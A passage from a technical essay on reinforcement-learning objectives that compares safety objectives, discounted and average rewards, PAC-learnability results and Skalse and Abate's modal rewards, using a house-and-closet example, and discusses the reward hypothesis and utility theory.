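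Learners also have to work with slightly wrong estimates of these probabilities, which can be disastrous for safety objectives. Suppose an agent on a ledge can stand perfectly safely, and jumping is always fatal. In the agent's model, it slips with probability 0.001 at each step if it stands, and lands safely with probability 0.001 if it jumps. An agent that stands there forever is then certain to fall eventually in the model, so jumping gives it the best chance of staying safe forever. A discounted reward is much less sensitive to this error. If the agent gets 1 for each safe step and γ is 0.9, standing is worth 10 in reality and about 9.9 in the model.

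Alur and colleagues use this contrast to prove that no reduction of a certain kind turns safety objectives into discounted rewards. These reductions run the old environment for at most one step per new step, and policies close to optimal for the new objective must also be close to optimal for the original one. If such a reduction existed, a small change in the old environment would make only a small change in the new one, so a policy close to optimal for the discounted reward would stay close to optimal. Translating it back would give a policy that also stays close to optimal for the safety objective when the old environment changes, which is not always possible. The proof extends to any bounded number of old steps per new step.

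### What can an agent learn in a limited number of steps?

An objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a learner can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability within a bounded number of steps. The bound may depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable.

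Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an objective in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "Stay in the hall for two steps" meets this condition, but natural LTL versions of three standard control problems do not: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there.

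For example, suppose an agent has two buttons. Each press of the first opens the way to a goal with probability p, and each press of the second drops the agent into a pit with probability p. Always pressing the first button reaches the goal with probability 1, and always pressing the second never does. If p is one in a million, an agent that doesn't know which button is which and presses them 10,000 times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing happen, and then it can only guess. More presses would help, but for any number fixed in advance, p could be so small that the agent would still probably see nothing.

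The house objective has the same problem, even though it uses discounting. One closet door might latch permanently, while another opens from inside on one try in a million. The hall is unreachable from the first closet but reachable from the second, so entering and staying scores −9 in the first case and 9 in the second. After 10,000 tries, the agent will almost certainly have the same evidence in both cases. If it then enters with probability x, it falls 9x short of the best score with the permanent latch and 9(1 − x) short without it, so it is at least 4.5 short in one of the two houses. If someone told the agent its penalty at every step, the objective would be an ordinary discounted reward that the agent could learn, but that person would have to know whether the door ever opens.

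*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition for learnability that applies beyond temporal logic. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for any desired accuracy, some fixed number of early steps determines every run's score to within that accuracy. Discounted reward meets this definition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the score. "Eventually reach the garden" isn't uniformly continuous, because two runs can be identical for any number of steps before only one enters the garden.

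Every uniformly continuous objective is provably PAC-learnable if we count only the steps the agent needs, not its computation. If a program can also calculate better and better approximations of the score, the computation is bounded too. The proof drops everything after the early steps, which leaves a finite-horizon problem. The theorem covers discounted reward machines and two proposed substitutes for LTL objectives. Uniform continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

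A designer can therefore get a guarantee by replacing "eventually reach the garden" with a discounted reward for arriving. But the guarantee covers only the discounted reward, and a learner that maximizes it may still take the shortcut instead of the porch. The theorem assumes that each run has a known score, so it doesn't apply to the house objective until someone supplies the missing facts.

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantees. Some methods that Alur and colleagues cite assume a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. If the closet door either never opens or opens on at least 1 try in 100, then 299 failed tries are strong evidence of a latch, since a door that can open would stay shut that long less than 5% of the time. Another method assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For "stay able to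 return", this knowledge is enough to determine the answer, because whether the hall is reachable depends only on which transitions are possible.

### Average rewards with a memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answers the question about average rewards that Alur and colleagues left open. It considers ω-regular objectives, which are those a finite automaton can check on an infinite run. They include everything LTL can express.

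Rewards without memory can't express all of these objectives, even if the designer knows every transition probability. Suppose a driver should stop for petrol exactly once. Apart from that stop, she drives forever, so her long-run average reward is the reward for one step of driving, which is the same average she would get if she never stopped.

A finite reward machine can express all of these objectives, and it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Its memory includes every transition that has occurred so far. From these, it calculates the states where the agent could stay forever while satisfying the objective, and picks actions that would keep the agent there. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in one of those states and takes the chosen actions. If the agent takes a different action, the rewards stop until the agent discovers a new transition.

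A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the objective, and both have the same best achievable value. So policies that are nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the objective. Among worse policies, the reward and the objective can give different rankings, because an agent that satisfies the objective with different actions may receive no reward.

The machine can also be enormous. A house with three rooms and four actions has 36 conceivable transitions, so there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, sets of transitions that the machine might need to remember. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many internal states as the automaton that checks the objective.

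The paper also gives the first algorithm guaranteed to learn optimal policies for these objectives in the limit with no prior information about the transition probabilities. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on all the policies are optimal. For the porch door that opens on 1 try in 100, the discount factor becomes high enough after about 9,900 rounds. But there is no way to tell during learning whether enough rounds have passed, because the door could open even more rarely than the current discount factor allows for.

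This method doesn't work for the house objective, because even a machine that records every transition can't determine whether an agent that never tried the door could have left.

### Learning what could be reached

Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm for modal rewards, in which an agent learns which options it has at the same time as it learns how to act. The designer describes each option as an *affordance*, made up of a reward Rᵢ and a discount factor γᵢ. Let Vᵢ(s) be the highest discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could get from state s. The main reward can depend on the current step and on these values, as long as it changes continuously with the values.

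For "always be able to return", R₁ is 1 for entering the starting state and 0 otherwise, and γ₁ is close to 1. Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the agent's ordinary reward by tanh V₁(s′), which is 0 if the agent can't return from the next state and close to 1 if it easily can. For "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable", R₁ is 1 for entering an unsafe state, γ₁ is 0.7, and they subtract V₁(s′) from the ordinary reward. If unsafe states end the run, this penalty is 1 when an unsafe state is one step away, 0.24 when it is five steps away and 0.04 when it is ten.

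The multiplication can encourage the wrong behavior if the ordinary reward is negative. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it delivers a parcel. In the latched closet, that reward is multiplied by 0, so the robot does best by locking itself in. Subtracting 2(1 − tanh V₁(s)) from the reward instead avoids this and comes close to the original house objective.

With k affordances, the agent keeps k + 1 tables of Q-values, one for each affordance and one for the main reward. After each move from s to s′, it updates all the affordances by Q-learning, which moves Qᵢ(s, a) toward

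Rᵢ + γᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′), with the maximum over actions a′.

It then calculates the main reward from its current estimates of the affordances and updates the main table.

The maximum lets the agent learn what it *could* do rather than what it *will* do. Suppose the closet door opens, but the agent nearly always stays inside. A method that learned the value of the agent's own behavior would give a low estimate of its prospects of returning. Q-learning estimates the value of the best behavior, so the agent can learn from occasional tries at the door that it could leave. Skalse and Abate therefore call this kind of "off-policy" learning crucial.

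The scheme also makes it less important to distinguish a latched door from one that opens on one try in a million. Suppose γ₁ is 0.99 and each step in the hall counts as entering it. In the closet, V₁ is then about 50 if the door opens on 1 try in 100, about 0.01 if it opens on 1 try in a million, and 0 if it latches. The reward is almost the same in the last two cases, so confusing them has little effect. But this is no longer quite the original instruction, which depended only on whether the agent could return at all.

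Skalse and Abate also suggest replacing affordances with formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic, such as "the agent has a positive chance of reaching the hall". This would bring the problem back, because the formula is true for the one-in-a-million door and false for the latched one.

The designer can use the same short description in every house, but some instructions need many affordances. Counting reachable states requires one affordance for each state, so with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the agent has to learn roughly 4 million Q-values instead of 4,000.

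Skalse and Abate only sketch the scheme. They expect it to converge in small environments but don't prove that it does, and they leave implementation and testing to later work. They also worry that an agent searching for the main reward may neglect places where it could learn about its affordances. Attainable utility preservation also relies on learned estimates of this kind, so Turner and colleagues' tests in SafeLife are some evidence that such rewards can work in practice.

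### Testing a door from the inside

The affordance estimates converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In environment 1, it can't do this in a single run, because once it enters the closet it never sees the hall or the garden again and can't correct mistaken estimates about them. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed in the environments where staying able to return matters most.

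Both Alur and colleagues and Yang and colleagues let the learner return to the starting state at any time, although Alur and colleagues believe their results also hold without such resets. A simulator can easily provide resets, but the learning algorithm must not treat them as moves the agent can make. If it records a reset as a move from the closet to the hall, Q-learning will compute values as if the agent could leave every closet.

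Without resets, any test can trap the agent. Suppose a house has 10 closets, and each has a 10% chance of latching. An agent that tests them one after another has a 35% chance of getting through all 10, and it enters about 6.5 of them on average. With resets, it could test them all in about 20 steps.

The agent's initial Q-values then matter a great deal, because they act as a guess about the door. If they all start at 0, the agent treats every closet as locked and may never go in to check, so it loses 9 in environment 2. If the values for returning start high, it goes into the closet expecting to be able to leave, and loses 9 in environment 1.

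The agent loses much less by gathering evidence from outside the closet. It might rattle the door before going in, or learn from similar doors elsewhere. A person with a key could let it out during training, although the agent would have to learn not to count on her help.

Training in a simulator is safe, but it is only as informative as the simulator is accurate. Skalse and Abate suggest telling the agent to avoid states near danger. This helps if the simulation includes the danger and merely underestimates how likely the agent is to end up in it. But if the simulated closet lacks the real one's latch, the agent will learn that it can always get out, and it will discover the mistake only when it is trapped in a real closet.

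## Are the two framings notational variants?

One could argue that option-based objectives and utilities over trajectories are one theory in two notations, and that choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Even a clumsy translation between them could preserve the content, just as Roman and Arabic numerals describe the same numbers although long division is much harder in Roman numerals.

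Philosophers of science ask a similar question about physical theories. To be equivalent, two theories must at least agree on every case that both cover. Clark Glymour argued around 1970 that each must also be able to define the other's terms. The standard version of this requirement is *definitional equivalence*. Each theory's claims must remain true when translated into the other's terms, and translating a statement there and back must give an equivalent statement.

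For example, suppose one economist takes "better than" as basic and another takes "at least as good as". The first can define "A is at least as good as B" as "B isn't better than A". The second can define "A is better than B" as "B isn't at least as good as A". If we translate "A is better than B" into the second economist's terms and back, we get "it's false that A isn't better than B", which is equivalent to the original sentence.

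This works only if any two things can be compared. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference between them at all. In the first case, each fruit is "at least as good as" the other, while in the second, neither is. Neither fruit is "better than" the other in either case, so the first economist can't tell the two cases apart. When some things are incomparable, the second economist can still define everything the first can express, but the first can't define everything the second can.

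Being able to translate back isn't enough to make two framings notational variants either. Multiplying every reward by −1 can be undone by doing it again, but it turns the best policy into the worst.

### Translating there and back

For objectives, we can translate one, translate it back, and check whether the result ranks all policies as the original did in every environment. (As before, rescaling and potential-based shaping make no difference.)

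An ordinary Markov reward R passes this test. It translates to the modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) = R(s, a), which ignores the transition function. To translate back, we evaluate R◇ in any environment, which gives R.

Translating the house objective into a reward and back changes it. In environment 1, where the door latches, the objective becomes a reward of −1 for each step in the closet. Translating this back gives a modal reward with the same penalty, whatever the door is like. In environment 2, the original objective gives 9 to an agent that enters the closet and stays, while the new one gives it −9.

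Many objectives share this translation. Suppose the closet could have any of ten doors, and an objective gives each closet step either +1 or −1 depending on the door. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such objectives, and 512 of them give −1 behind the latched door. All 512 become the same ordinary reward in environment 1, so no rule can recover the original objective from that reward. This follows from Skalse and Abate's definition of a modal reward, which allows the reward's values under one transition function to be unrelated to its values under another. A list of the ordinary rewards for every possible environment would determine the original objective, but that list is the modal reward written as a table.

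There are also utilities over trajectories that no modal reward can match, such as the logarithm of a return in an environment where no Markov reward reproduces it. Neither framing therefore contains the other, and the objectives they share are the Markov rewards.

Extended outcomes do make the translation reversible. Recall that U⁺(τ, ξ) adds up the discounted modal rewards along a trajectory ξ. If we know U⁺, we can recover the modal reward by imagining a trajectory that repeats one state and action forever:

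R◇(s, a, τ) = (1 − γ) · U⁺(τ, ξ), where ξ is s, a, s, a, …

With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts in the latched closet and stays there gets a U⁺ of −10. A tenth of that is −1, the original reward for the step. The repeated trajectory doesn't have to be possible in the environment, because Skalse and Abate count every sequence of states and actions as a trajectory.

Modal rewards and extended utilities of this form are therefore notational variants, two ways of writing the same option-based objective. But U⁺ isn't a utility over what happens, since it gives the same run −9 in one house and 9 in the other. Both forms use the arithmetic of expected utility, but without the assumption that only what actually happens matters.

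### Do rewards capture every goal?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is true if a goal is a single deterministic policy without memory, since some reward always makes such a policy optimal. They prefer to treat goals as preferences, which also compare suboptimal behaviors.

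*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing reward. For instance, a squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find good nuts and memory to find them again. Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can produce any behavior by choosing a reward to suit it, but they argue that many simple rewards would produce these abilities without being designed to. This could be true even if some goals had no matching reward.

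They also say that rewards can represent risk-averse utilities. This is consistent with the earlier proof about the logarithm of a return because, in their setup, the agent observes the reward, and the environment that produces it may depend on the whole history. The environment could give 0 until the last step of a run and then give the logarithm of the total.

This setup can also handle the house objective, because each environment comes with its own reward signal. But someone has to decide which signal each house should have, and a rule for deciding this is a modal reward.

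Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The goal does not refer to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. They add a fifth axiom to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose A and B are lotteries over what happens next, and t is a step that comes before either. The axiom requires that putting t in front multiplies the difference in value between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is 1, for example, a coin flip between "t, then A" and "B" must be as good as a coin flip between "t, then B" and "A".

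Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, which may vary from step to step, such that the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

This covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end. It also lets Bowling and colleagues explain proposed counterexamples by identifying the axiom or assumption that each one violates. One such counterexample is a task with a constraint. Suppose a robot should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its chance of breaking a vase to at most 10%. Plan A earns 1 and never breaks the vase, plan B earns 2 and always breaks it, and plan C earns nothing and never breaks it. The designer prefers A to B, because B violates the constraint. Now suppose she must choose between a 10% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, with C otherwise. The mixture with A earns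 0.1 on average. The mixture with B earns 0.2 on average and breaks the vase exactly 10% of the time, which the constraint allows, so she prefers it. Mixing both plans with C has reversed her preference, which violates the independence axiom.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate draw the opposite conclusion from tasks like these. They argue that multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks are all natural to describe, so the hypothesis fails if Markov rewards can't express them. In a later paper, they prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of them. The dispute about constrained tasks is therefore more about whether something that violates independence should count as a goal than about the mathematics.

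The house objective is a harder case for Bowling and colleagues because it satisfies all five axioms within each house. It does violate their assumption that a goal makes no reference to the environment, so they can say it isn't a goal in their sense, but they can't say it is irrational.

Their reason for the assumption doesn't count against the house objective either. They object to defining a goal as a ranking of behaviors in a given environment, because that leaves the agent little to do except carry out the chosen behavior. If the goal is defined first, the agent still has to learn what the environment is like and how to achieve the goal there. But a designer can also write down "always be able to return" before she knows anything about the house, and the agent then has just as much to learn.

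Bowling and colleagues allow the preferences to be about what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. If the designer can see the latch, her history includes it and an ordinary reward is enough, as it was when the modeler put the latch into the state.

David Abel, a co-author of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, later co-wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which lists the hypothesis among the field's questionable habits. The other two are modeling environments more than agents and treating learning as solving a task instead of adapting.

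### Preferences without complete histories

The AI researcher Abram Demski questions whether preferences have to start from complete histories of the world. Real agents can't represent such histories, but they can care about particular events. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if anyone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. A program that reads the history step by step can never establish that the utility is 0, because someone might still press the button later. But the agent can still think there is a 70% chance that someone will press it, and act on that.

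Demski favors Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. It gives probabilities and values directly to events and doesn't require complete histories underneath them. If two events A and B can't both happen, the value of "A or B" must be the average of their values, weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In the house, "the agent enters the closet and stays" divides into a case where the door latches, worth −9, and a case where it opens, worth 9. If the two are equally likely, the whole event is worth 0, as it was for the Bayesian agent with a 50% prior. "The door latches" is also an event, so the designer can assign it a value without extending the outcomes.

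This removes the question of what utility must be a function of, but the original disagreement remains. The disagreement is about whether value can change with what the agent could have done, even when everything it does and everywhere it goes stay the same. It can't for someone who cares only about what happens, but it does for someone with the house objective. Jeffrey's theory can express both views, but it doesn't make them equivalent.

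### What a representation explains

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent that avoids certain losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that this conclusion has almost no content if utility can depend on the whole history. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. We therefore can't tell what a robot will do, or whether it has goals in any ordinary sense, just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function over histories.

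Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, compares utility theory with behaviorism in psychology. Behaviorism was more formal than everyday talk about beliefs and desires and led to useful work, but he thinks it was less accurate. He considers utility theory a useful supplement but misleading as the main way to think about an advanced agent's goals. For example, many people follow rules such as "don't lie", which are simple to state in ordinary language but complicated to write as utilities over outcomes.

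Demski agrees that utility theory doesn't strictly rule out any behavior, but he prefers simple explanations, since agents with simple utilities and beliefs behave differently from agents with simple policies. The simplest account of the twitching robot is that it twitches, and adding a utility function explains nothing more. Writing down the policy of a strong chess program, by contrast, would take an enormous table, while "it tries to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, reports that Sutton similarly follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behavior.

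By this standard, the existence of an equivalent reward in environment 1 doesn't show that the reward explains the agent.

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about "consequentializing", which means restating a moral rule as a ranking of outcomes. A rule that forbids lying even to prevent other people's lies becomes a ranking in which my lying now is worse than several lies by others. Critics reply that two theories can permit the same acts for different reasons.

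### Changing the door

Suppose an observer watches an agent in environment 1 that always stays out of the closet. The agent may dislike closets, or it may have the house objective and dislike being locked in. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so watching longer won't show which is right. The observer should remove the latch and show the agent that the door now opens. An agent that dislikes closets will still stay out, while an agent with the house objective will go in.

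If agents act against their objective 10% of the time and the observer starts with even odds, seeing the agent enter raises the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the house objective.

One could still say that the agent likes closets in one house and dislikes them in the other. This fits everything seen so far, but it makes no prediction about the next closet, so we might give each choice a probability of 0.5. The house objective gives each choice it predicts a probability of 0.9. If the agent makes the predicted choice at ten new closets, some latched and some not, the odds in favor of the house objective rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. Ordinary rewards can match the agent's behavior in every house, but predicting its behavior in a new house requires the rule that generates those rewards.

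The agent also has to know that the door has changed. If it still thinks there is a 90% chance of a latch, entering and staying is worth 9 × (1 − 1.8) = −7.2 under the house objective, so it stays out, just as an agent that dislikes closets would. The observer could instead leave the latch in place and convince the agent that it is gone, and going in would then be evidence for the house objective.

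The same kind of test can favor an ordinary utility, so which framing predicts better depends on the agent. Suppose an agent spends its days in the garden, from which it can reach every room. It may like the garden itself, or it may go there only when it can get back. Now suppose the builder installs a gate that locks behind anyone who enters. If the agent knows this and still goes in, a liking for the garden explains its behavior better than a desire to keep its options open.

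An agent might also avoid the latched closet because it expects to need the hall later. It would enter if the latch were removed, as an agent with the house objective would, so changing the door doesn't distinguish the two explanations. To tell them apart, the observer would have to convince the agent that it will never need the hall again, much as the diner became certain that she would want fish. No behavior can distinguish a modal reward from the matching extended utility, because they rank all policies alike in every environment.

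Looking inside the agent could provide further evidence. In Skalse and Abate's proposed learning scheme, an agent keeps a separate estimate of how well it could get back to the start, and its main reward depends on that estimate. An investigator could hold the estimate at zero for a closet that opens, let the agent keep learning, and see whether it begins to avoid the closet. The investigator would have to show that the estimate affects how the agent values runs in which it never tries to leave. Finding such an estimate would prove little by itself, since any agent that plans a route needs to know where it can go.
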